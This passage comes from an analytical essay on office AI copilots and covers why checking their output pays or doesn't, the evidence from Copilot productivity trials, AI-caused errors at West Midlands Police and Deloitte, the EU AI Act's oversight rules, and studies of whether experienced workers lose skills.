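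Larger collections of text show the same pattern. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, which found that language models made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content alone. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research that found convergence even between different companies' models, so switching vendors may not restore variety. But the models do differ in some ways. In the drafts that Sakai's team generated, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about 10 expressions of deference or indirectness per 100 words, while GPT-5.5 used about 7.

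Uniform wording does no harm in a delivery confirmation, and firms have long used templates for these. It is more of a problem when readers draw conclusions from the tone. A Japanese manager may take an unusually blunt refusal as a sign of anger when the bluntness is only the software's default.

### Suggested replies and the person who receives them

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied both sides of a conversation. In their first experiment, 219 pairs of online workers discussed a policy issue by text message for about seven minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each person, separately, to have Google's ready-made replies or not, and partners couldn't see who had them. This let the researchers estimate the effect of using the replies apart from any differences between people who chose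 to use them and people who didn't.

People rated partners who used more suggested replies as more cooperative and felt closer to them. These estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on cooperation could plausibly be anywhere from under a fifth to nearly twice the estimate. But people who *suspected* their partner of using suggested replies rated that partner as less cooperative and more dominant. Their suspicions were only weakly related to actual use (a correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be perfect), so some people were probably rated worse for replies they had typed themselves. It could also be that people suspected a partner of using suggested replies because they already found that partner cold.

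In a second experiment with 291 pairs, negative suggested replies made conversations more negative than Google's suggestions did, with an effect size of about 0.3. The difference almost vanished when the researchers looked only at the messages people had typed themselves. In the experiments on opinions, by contrast, suggestions also affected people who accepted little or none of the suggested text.

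In a survey of 727 people that the University of Chicago also describes, writers' odds of considering it necessary to disclose AI use were nearly 80% lower than readers'. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, links readers' negative reactions more to the impression that the sender left the personal effort to AI than to AI itself. Readers probably don't react this way to routine messages such as delivery confirmations, because people don't expect much effort in them, but they might react this way to an apology sent to a customer.

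### Time saved and help in a second language

The main benefit of suggested text is speed, but the time saved varies a lot. In the essays on social media, people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner, because reading suggestions used up much of the time they saved. In the text-message experiment, people with suggested replies sent 10% more messages a minute. Agarwal and colleagues found much larger savings. Indian participants finished 35% faster and Americans 30% faster. Their assistant used a newer model and showed suggestions sooner, and the texts only had to be 50 words long.

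*Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a six-month field experiment in 66 firms, in which knowledge workers with access to a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. That figure covers everything the tool did, so it doesn't show how much came from suggested text.

The Indian participants, for most of whom English was probably not a first language, accepted more suggestions than the Americans, and about half of their final text came from the AI. But they saved less time per accepted suggestion and more often had to change what they accepted. A grammar checker found fewer errors in the texts they wrote with AI, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

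The Indian writers' vocabulary became as varied as that of the American texts. Agarwal and colleagues count this as a loss of Indian style, but a worker in Mumbai who writes to American clients all day might consider it the software's most useful effect.

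## What checking costs and who answers for mistakes

A copilot is meant to save time, and checking its work uses some of that time up again. Whether a check is worth it depends on the chance that the output contains an error (p), the chance that the check catches the error (d, the detection rate), the loss if nobody catches it (L) and the cost of the check (c). Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

In a made-up example, a copilot gets 2% of documents wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, an uncaught error costs the firm $1,000, and a check takes $10 worth of time. Each check then prevents an average loss of $12 (0.02 × 0.6 × $1,000), so checking saves the firm an average of $2 per document.

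The worker may not. Suppose the worker bears a quarter of the loss, perhaps as an evening of repairs or a worse appraisal, but has to find all of the time for the check. The check is then worth $3 to the worker and costs $10, and a sensible worker skips it. This doesn't require automation bias, since the worker may know exactly how often the copilot is wrong. With these numbers, the worker would have to bear five-sixths of the loss before checking paid. (This assumes that the time comes out of the worker's own day, as it does for somebody with a deadline and a fixed pile of work. A worker paid by the hour with no backlog loses little by checking.)

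Small changes can also reverse the firm's answer. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39% of silent defects. At that detection rate, a check prevents only $7.80 of losses and no longer pays for itself. Checking also stops paying for itself if workers lose the skills it depends on. If instead the copilot improves and gets only 1% of documents wrong, a check prevents $6 of losses. Better copilots therefore make routine checks harder to justify, and a firm would do better to save its reviewers for documents where a mistake is expensive. If a reviewer wrongly flags 10% of correct documents and each false flag wastes $30 of somebody's time, false flags add almost $3 per document to the cost of checking, more than the $2 the firm gained.

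The loss can differ from the size of the error. A budget that is €720 too high may cost the catering firm nothing if nobody acts on it. The harmless-looking reply that accepts the new carton price costs the firm €720 a month from February to May, or €2,880, if the purchase agreement fixes the old price until June. With the same 2% and 60%, checking the reply against the agreement is worth about €35, which easily covers ten minutes of a worker's time.

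### Good and bad checkers with the same tool

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a fuller model of this decision. Their worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI and not check. If the worker catches an error, they redo the task by hand, which takes time and may fail as well. The worker's net gain from checking is therefore

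chance of an AI error × detection rate × (value of a repair − cost of redoing the task) − cost of checking

where the value of a repair allows for the chance that it fails. The firm makes a similar calculation, but it has more at stake in each success or failure and feels only part of the worker's effort.

In the paper's main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. The formulas give the following results for a worker of middling speed, in arbitrary units of value:

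| | Value to the worker | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Does everything by hand | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Uses AI, checks too poorly to bother | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Uses AI, catches 58% of its errors | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Workers who check the AI's output well and those who check it poorly are both better off with the AI and choose to use it. But the firm benefits only when good checkers use it, and poor checkers leave it worse off than it was without the AI. A firm that looks only at how fast its workers finish, or how much they like the tool, couldn't tell good checkers from poor ones.

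Huang and colleagues also show that behaviour can change abruptly. In their model, each extra task given to the AI brings the worker the same gain or loss, so the worker hands over every task if using AI is even slightly worthwhile and none if it is slightly unprofitable. A modest upgrade to a copilot could therefore lead a worker to switch from doing all the work by hand to approving all of it unread.

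The model assumes that workers know how reliable the AI is and how well they check it, but the evidence on confidence makes this doubtful. The example also depends on the AI being worse than the worker. If the AI got 80% of tasks right, the value to the firm would rise to 8.8 even if workers didn't check its output.

### What the productivity trials counted

The best evidence on time saved comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, ran with 7,137 workers in 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers got Copilot and could use it or ignore it for six months. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent in each program. (The earlier figure of two hours a week saved on email probably comes from this trial. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft.)

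Time spent on email changed most. Workers had spent 11.7 hours a week on it, and those who were offered Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average. The researchers estimate that people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. They answered about as many email conversations as before.

Time in meetings didn't change, even though workers used Copilot more in Teams, Microsoft's meeting program, than anywhere else. The researchers suggest that people could change how they handled their own inbox without asking anyone, but shortening meetings requires everybody's agreement. Workers who were offered Copilot finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 14% sooner, while documents they wrote alone took as long as before.

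The trial can't show how much of the time saving came from skipped checks. If a worker reads a draft in Outlook before sending it, the software doesn't separate that check from other email time. If the worker reads Copilot's summary of a long email conversation without opening the original, the recorded saving is the same whether the summary was right or wrong. The researchers saw none of the content, so they couldn't measure its quality, and they didn't measure the time of colleagues who received the emails.

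British civil servants tested Copilot in late 2024, and three evaluations reached different results. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 employees in 12 organisations and found an average saving of 26 minutes a day. That figure comes from a survey in which 7,115 people picked a range, such as "more than an hour". There was no comparison group, and nobody asked respondents to subtract the time they spent checking Copilot's output.

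The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. It put the saving at 19 minutes a day "across 8 routine tasks", but this seems to be the average per task. The eight estimates run from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information, and add up to 155 minutes. A saving of more than two and a half hours a day is hard to believe, particularly as only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour.

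The estimated time saving also depends heavily on whether the analysts adjusted for users' interest in AI. Licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. The estimate was 10 to 12 minutes before the adjustment and 19 minutes after it. In interviews, some users told the Department for Work and Pensions that checking the output had cancelled the saving.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) counted more of the hidden work. Three hundred staff kept a diary of each task they used Copilot for. The analysts counted the time as lost when someone threw the output away or did the task only because Copilot made it possible. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and on editing documents from 1.7 hours to 0.4.

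In the diary, people reported spending less time on quality assurance for 51% of the emails they wrote with Copilot, and more time for 30% of the presentations. Less time on emails could mean that the drafts were good or that people trusted them too readily, and the diary data don't show which.

The department then watched 11 people do short tasks, with or without Copilot, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users summarised reports in about 13 minutes, against 42 minutes for the others, and scored higher for accuracy (4 out of 5 against 2.5). But they took longer to analyse data in Excel (25 minutes against about 21) and scored lower (1.5 against 2.7). With two or three people in each group, one skilled participant could have produced these differences.

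| Trial | Main result | Time spent checking | Quality of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | 1.3 fewer hours of email a week | Mixed in with other time | Not measured |
| Government Digital Service | 26 minutes a day saved | Not asked about | Users' opinions |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 19 minutes, probably per task | Mentioned in interviews | Users' satisfaction with their own work |
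| Department for Business and Trade | Small savings on most tasks | More or less time than usual | Scored for 11 people |

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. This doesn't contradict the 26-minute saving, because measuring productivity wasn't a main aim of the evaluation and some people used the time for training or a lunchtime walk. The three results also aren't independent, because both departments took part in the larger experiment.

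Copilot probably saves office workers some time, especially on email. None of the four trials shows how much of that time would be left after checking Copilot's output properly and fixing any missed errors. All four used versions of Copilot that are now at least two years old.

### Work passed on to colleagues

When a worker doesn't check a copilot's output, a colleague often suffers the consequences, rather than the worker or the firm's customer. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp introduced the word "workslop" for AI-made work that "appears polished but lacks real substance" (quoted in Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025).

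BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports on a survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States. It found that 40% had received workslop in the previous month and that each incident took about two hours to sort out. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. Those two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, which makes the average across all employees about $74 a month.

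The survey shows that many people feel burdened by this kind of work, but it is weak evidence of how large the burden is. Respondents decided for themselves what counted, often couldn't have known whether AI had produced it, and estimated the hours from memory. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports their guess, covering hundreds of documents, that 15.4% of the work they received fitted the description. People also sent each other thin reports before 2022, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison. BetterUp sells training that it presents as a remedy.

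In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 of roughly 990 respondents described AI as moving work to the recipient, who then had to verify claims or find the point in a long text. One complained about colleagues who send AI-generated documents with a note asking the reader to verify them, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME". Another had already asked the AI a question and resented getting the same question back with an AI's answer attached.

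A firm is usually worse off when the sender leaves the checking to the recipients. If a report goes to ten people and each check costs $10, the firm spends $100 instead of the $10 it would spend if only the sender checked. The recipients probably also know less about the sources, so they take longer to check the report or catch fewer mistakes. It can still be reasonable to send an unchecked draft to one person who knows the subject much better, as long as the sender says it is unchecked and the recipient has agreed to check it.

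*Queue & AI* (2026) argues that average review times can hide delays, because a few documents that need a lot of rework hold up everything behind them. Suppose a reviewer receives an average of five documents an hour, at random times, and each takes exactly ten minutes to review. By the standard formula for queues, a document waits an average of 25 minutes before the reviewer starts on it. Now suppose that AI cuts the review to five minutes for nine out of ten documents, but the tenth takes 50 minutes because the reviewer has to rebuild it. The average review time falls to 9.5 minutes, but the average wait rises to almost 55. A trial that reported only the average review time would make this look like an improvement.

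### Calling the software an employee

Some firms not only name their AI agents but also list them on the organisation chart. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested whether this changes how managers review the agents' work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its chart.

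Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes the experiment that followed. The managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. They all got the same documents, but a third of them read that an AI tool had produced the documents, a third that the documents came from a human team member named Alex, and a third that they came from an AI team member named Alex-3. The researchers analysed 813 responses.

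The label made no statistically significant difference across all managers, but an effect appeared among those whose organisations already had AI "employees". In that group, managers who thought Alex-3 had written the documents did 16% worse on the researchers' measure of review than those who thought an AI tool had written them. They also asked for additional review more often and put less of the responsibility on themselves.

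BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that, in a study of more than 1,200 managers, those who saw AI framed as an employee found 18% fewer errors, accepted 9 percentage points less accountability, and assigned 8 points more to the AI. These figures are for managers at firms that list AI on the organization chart, but the article omits the overall result, so a reader would think they applied to managers in general. If 23% of the 813 participants came from such firms, the subgroup had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label, so the estimates are uncertain.

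The subgroup result is still plausible. Managers who work beside an AI with a job title may take the name "Alex-3" to mean that somebody else is responsible, whereas managers whose firms have no such agents see just a name in an experiment. One manager told the researchers that when their firm's agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, colleagues ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" But a firm can't penalize software, so shifting blame to it gives people less reason to check its work and does not make the software any better.

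In the experiment's control group, 98% of managers asked for an additional review when it cost them nothing, compared with 45% when it had a cost. Matthew Kropp of BCG, interviewed in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), calls the extra requests "passing the buck". That is sometimes unfair, since a manager who knows they can't judge a budget is right to ask someone who can. Still, the results mean that the number of reviews is a poor sign of how carefully anyone reviewed.

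### Two errors that reached the public

On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without visiting supporters. The authorities had banned them, partly because of a risk assessment by West Midlands Police. The assessment mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never taken place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told a committee of MPs that no AI had been involved and that the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search", according to Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle*. He corrected this in a January 2026 letter, quoted in The JC, a British newspaper, writing that the false result "arose as result of a use of Microsoft Co Pilot". He said he had believed the earlier explanation and had not meant to mislead anyone.

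Several people could have caught the error: the person who used Copilot, whoever put the error in the assessment, the senior officers responsible for the assessment, and the officials who received it. Any of them could have looked for the match in either club's list of results, which takes about a minute. In the formula, c was tiny, d was close to 100% for anyone who looked, and L was large, so the case for checking was very clear.

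Nobody checked, probably because the match fitted what the force already thought. HMICFRS's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), a letter from the police inspectorate to the Home Secretary, reviews how the force handled its information. Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reports that the inspectorate found confirmation bias. The chief inspector also found that the force hadn't engaged enough with the Jewish community, and criticised a lack of attention to important details "including at the most senior levels", as quoted by the Home Secretary in The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). Copilot supplied one false item to an assessment that had other faults, so it would be wrong to say that the software caused the ban.

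The second mistake, the false explanation to MPs, shows a harm that the formula leaves out. Once the match was in the assessment, it looked like any other police information. Guildford's advisers apparently didn't know where it had come from, and the force needed weeks to find out. Noting the source beside the claim would have prevented this and might have prompted someone to check.

The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had no confidence in Guildford. Moore reported for the broadcaster LBC that the local police and crime commissioner, who had the power to dismiss Guildford, at first declined to do so. Guildford retired on 16 January 2026. The person who answered for the error therefore led the organisation and, by his own account, hadn't known that AI was involved.

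Deloitte Australia's errors were easier to trace. The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the firm about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist, including a book credited to a colleague in a different field. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

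In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o through a system the department had licensed. This wasn't an office copilot in the narrow sense, but a copilot in Word could make the same kinds of errors. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

The consultants could have caught the false references by looking them up. Even 150 references at three minutes each would take seven and a half hours, which is very little in a contract of that size. The partner in charge could have asked whether anyone had done this, and the department could have looked up a few before it published. Rudge knew the field well enough to find one title absurd, but a catalogue search would have exposed the false references just as well.

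Checking the references would not have shown whether the report's conclusions followed from its sources. The department's statement that the recommendations stood is reassuring only if somebody separately checked the reasoning from sources to conclusions. If removing the references did not change the recommendations, it is also unclear what they had contributed to the report.

In both cases the damage to the organisation's reputation far outweighed any direct financial cost, and an outsider had to force the correction. Academics and parliamentary committees rarely see errors that stay inside a firm, so these two cases can't show how common such errors are. They do show that an organisation with several layers of approval can let through a claim that one person could have disproved in a minute.

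### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

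Most office work falls outside these rules. A budget sheet, a supplier email or a meeting summary isn't high-risk under the Act, even if a mistake in it would be expensive. The office uses most likely to qualify concern decisions about people, which the Act lists in an annex:

- screening or ranking job applicants
- decisions about promotion, dismissal or working conditions
- assigning tasks on the basis of somebody's behaviour or personal traits
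- monitoring and evaluating employees' performance
- judging whether a private person is creditworthy

Exceptions cover narrow procedural tasks and improvements to work that a person has already finished. Correcting the grammar of a performance review would probably be exempt, but ranking applicants would not, because the exceptions never apply when a system profiles individuals.

A general office copilot isn't built for recruitment. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a general system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. A manager who pastes 80 CVs into a spreadsheet and asks the copilot for the best five could therefore give the firm these duties without its lawyers knowing.

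Under the 2024 text of the Act, the high-risk rules for these uses apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Many guides still give the original date, so an employer that uses AI in hiring should check the consolidated text. A weaker duty, which also covers ordinary copilots, has applied since February 2025. It requires organisations to take measures to give staff who use AI a sufficient understanding of it. The Commission's proposal would soften that duty too.

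Even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't set the share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider can meet part of it by making reviewers aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning people that an assistant was biased didn't stop it from shifting their opinions. The requirement that reviewers have competence and authority is more promising, because it affects whether they can recognise an error and are allowed to act on it.

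European data protection law also gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Regulators don't count token approval by a person as human involvement. If a recruiter approves 40 automated rejections in three minutes without opening an application, the firm will struggle to argue that a human made the decisions.

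For everything else, ordinary law generally treats the software as the firm's own tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a catering firm whose agent accepts a price of €4.60 a carton would be unwise to rely on the same argument.

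## Whether experienced workers lose skills

A bookkeeper who has kept budgets for ten years can work out that January's carton cost should be €4,800, not €5,520. If a copilot updates the budget, the bookkeeper seldom has to do this and may eventually lose the ability.

### How a skill fades

The simplest reason experienced workers could lose skills is lack of practice. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) defines skill decay as the loss of a skill that a person rarely or never uses. People can lose knowledge of facts and rules, such as when a price increase takes effect, or practical knowledge, such as how to build a budget that handles two prices in one year.

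Workers also get less feedback when they use a copilot. Someone who builds a spreadsheet by hand discovers many of their mistakes because a formula returns an error or a total looks absurd. A copilot that repairs its own broken formulas removes many of these chances to learn.

The third change is from producing work to approving it. Writing to the supplier requires a worker to remember the purchase agreement and decide what to say about it, while approving a draft only requires the worker to feel that it looks right, which is usually easier. Someone can therefore approve drafts comfortably long after they would struggle to write one. But a worker who checks the copilot's figure for January's cost by recalculating it still practices much the same skill as before, so two people with the same copilot may lose very different amounts of skill.

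An accountant who says "I couldn't do this without the software any more" may have lost the ability, or may still have it but doubt themselves after years without trying. They might be slow for a day and then fine, or they might have let the skill go because nobody needs it. Only lost ability directly makes someone worse at catching errors, though a worker who has lost confidence may also defer to the copilot when they shouldn't.

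### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983, writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they can't automate everything, so they keep an operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Operators who only watch lose the skill of running the process by hand, and they have to take over when something unusual has happened and the job is hardest. They also need to understand the process to notice when something is wrong, and people gain and keep that understanding largely by running it themselves.

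The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned the work by hand, which later operators would not have done.

An office worker rarely has to take over within seconds and can usually look things up or ask a colleague. The part of the argument that matters most for copilots is about supervision. Suppose a copilot gets 4% of items wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 0.8% of items end up with an uncaught error. A few years later, the copilot gets only 2% wrong, but the reviewers have lost skill and catch only 50% of the errors. Now 1.0% of items have an uncaught error, a quarter more than before, even though the copilot makes half as many errors.

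These numbers are illustrative, and modest changes reverse the result. If the reviewers still caught more than 60% of the errors, the firm would be better off than before. If the copilot's error rate fell below 0.8%, the firm would be better off even if nobody caught any errors. The net effect therefore depends on how quickly reviewers lose skill and how quickly the copilot improves.

A falling detection rate also wouldn't prove that reviewers had lost skill, because people tend to miss a larger share of rare errors anyway.

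### What a sound test requires

The most direct way to test for skill loss is to measure how well people do a task without the AI, both before they start using it and after months of use. Researchers would compare them with similar people who didn't use it during the same period.

The comparison group matters because scores can change for other reasons, such as a harder second test or a busier month. If copilot users' average score fell from 80 to 74 while the comparison group's fell from 80 to 78, the copilot would account for about four of the six points. Ideally, the researchers would decide at random who gets the copilot, since people who choose to use one may differ from those who don't.

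For office work, the test should include finding mistakes in a finished budget as well as building one, because most of the worry is about whether workers can still check the AI's work. Some people will do badly without AI because the task now seems tedious, so paying for correct answers would help to distinguish inability from lack of effort.

### The accounting firm

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest office case, an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, whose services included keeping clients' fixed-asset accounts. These accounts spread the cost of buildings, machines and similar items over several years (depreciation). The country's tax rules and accounting rules treat depreciation differently, so accountants have to track the gap between the two from year to year.

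In 2008 the firm introduced software that did this automatically. After seven years it dropped the software to simplify its computer systems. The replacement had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to Excel.

Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, a task the old software had done automatically. One accountant said "we kind of didn't even know" that the software did this. The firm had to call in consultants from the old software's vendor to trace the differences and produce correct tax reports.

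While they had the software, the accountants largely stopped keeping up with tax law, checking reports before sending them, and following how the software reached its figures. One pasted its suggested answers straight into replies to the tax agency. The software could display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. The firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date, and that person left soon after managers decided to drop the software.

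Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. Reliance on the software made the accountants complacent, so they paid less attention and lost skill. As their skills declined, the task would have been harder to do without the software, which gave them more reason to rely on it. Managers became complacent too, and saw no reason to make training compulsory because the work was fast and correct.

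This is a believable account of how skills fade in an office, but it gives little evidence of how much skill the accountants lost. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. The interviews began after the firm had dropped the software, so they depended on people's memories. Nobody had tested the accountants at any stage, and the study did not compare the firm with one that had kept doing the work by hand.

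Other factors could explain part of the accountants' trouble. Two of them joined the department around the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points as well as a longer-serving colleague, so some of what looks like forgetting is work they never learned. The tax rules also changed often, and even an accountant who had lost no skill would have found the job harder in a system that wasn't built for it.

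The accountants regained their skills. They studied old client files, worked out from exported spreadsheets how the software had made its calculations, and took courses that were now compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving, although John, the team leader, called the transition "really excruciating times".

Unlike a copilot, the old software followed fixed rules and hardly ever made a mistake. A copilot's mistakes give workers some reason to stay alert. They also mean a firm needs its workers' skills every day, rather than only when it changes software.

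### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known measurement of how well people work without AI after using it comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for polyps, small growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so doctors remove them. AI tools mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced the tool with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

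The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for this drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were otherwise alike, doctors missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

But the two groups of patients may not have been comparable. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't recorded. They also had no comparison clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall.

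The workload did change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 (including those with AI), and that tired or hurried doctors might find less. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase and attribute it mainly to Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which left the clinics with room for more patients from their waiting lists.

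The examinations *with* AI provide another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also lower than the 28.4% they had found on their own before the tool arrived. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful and the tool made up only part of the difference. Or perhaps patients in the second period simply had fewer adenomas to find. (The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.)

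Even if the AI did cause the fall, it is doubtful that the doctors had lost an ability. Budzyń and colleagues argue that nothing unrelated to the AI had changed the doctors' skills, because doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in such a short time. That is also a good reason to doubt that they forgot how to find adenomas within three months of getting an AI tool. It seems more likely that they paid less attention on days without it. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused. Inattention would still be bad for patients, but it might disappear much faster than a loss of skill.

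A Norwegian trial of a similar question found no significant change. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table compares the six experienced doctors with those in Poland.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
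| Examinations without AI, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| What the researchers counted | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Rate without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Use of AI during the second period | On other days | None |

The rate fell from start to end for three of the six Norwegian doctors and rose for the other three. The seven less experienced doctors showed no significant change either.

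The two results conflict less than they seem to. The adjusted Norwegian estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of about two. A true fall of two to five points would fit both studies, although they counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that AI may weaken unaided performance only while doctors are still using it on other days. This explanation would fit the idea of reduced attention.

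The Norwegian trial is also a weak test of the effects of depending on AI. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked using it. If they hardly relied on it, they had little opportunity to lose skill. Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. But it followed the same doctors for much longer and included more examinations by each experienced doctor, so it should count for at least as much.

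Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline after the tool was introduced. Doctors might have improved for other reasons over that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

The Polish result still gets more attention than the Norwegian one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning published in October, includes the fall found in the Polish study among its main findings but leaves out the Norwegian trial, which had appeared seven weeks before the review's first literature search. Sánchez does treat evidence of this kind as a signal that needs testing, which seems right. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori also call the Polish study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

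For office work, these studies are mainly useful as examples of how to measure skill loss. Spotting a polyp on a moving image takes visual attention, while working out why January's cost is wrong depends more on knowledge and reasoning, which may fade at a different rate.

### Surveys, interviews and a short experiment

Several other studies appear in discussions of deskilling but don't measure whether anyone lost a skill.

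*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German university three times over about six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also attempted four mathematical problems, and reported accuracy was 95% on the easiest and 48% on the hardest.

That fall in accuracy is from easier to harder problems, not over time as people used AI. The study had 21 participants in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. Some dropped out and new people joined, so at most 21 can have answered all three times, and a change between waves may reflect who answered. In the last wave, one person's answer changes a percentage by over four points. The study had no comparison group or significance tests, and the researchers call it a pilot. Participants could also use ChatGPT for the problems, so their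 scores don't show unaided performance.

Interviews with professionals provide evidence closer to office work. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI in hiring. They conclude that recruiters, especially junior ones, are losing knowledge of their field and the ability to make reasoned decisions about when to use AI. In a few cases, however, recruiters gained skills through AI.

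The interviews are better evidence that recruiters worry about losing skills than that they have lost them. Recruiters may well notice changes in their own work that an outsider would miss, but nobody tested their skills, and 22 people who agreed to an hour's interview can't show how common the problem is. The interviewers also worded their question to make deskilling sound normal, because people can be reluctant to admit to it. This probably produced franker answers, but it may also have encouraged some people to agree.

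The survey by Varanasi and colleagues has a similar weakness. They asked 403 professional writers how they saw AI and what they did to maintain their skills. Writers who saw AI more as a rival reported doing more to keep their skills up, while those who saw it more as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction. Those who saw it strongly as both reported high levels of skill maintenance and productivity. They write in the abstract that collaboration comes "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration", but a survey that asks people once about their habits can't show deterioration. The researchers also point out that people may not know how much skill they have lost.

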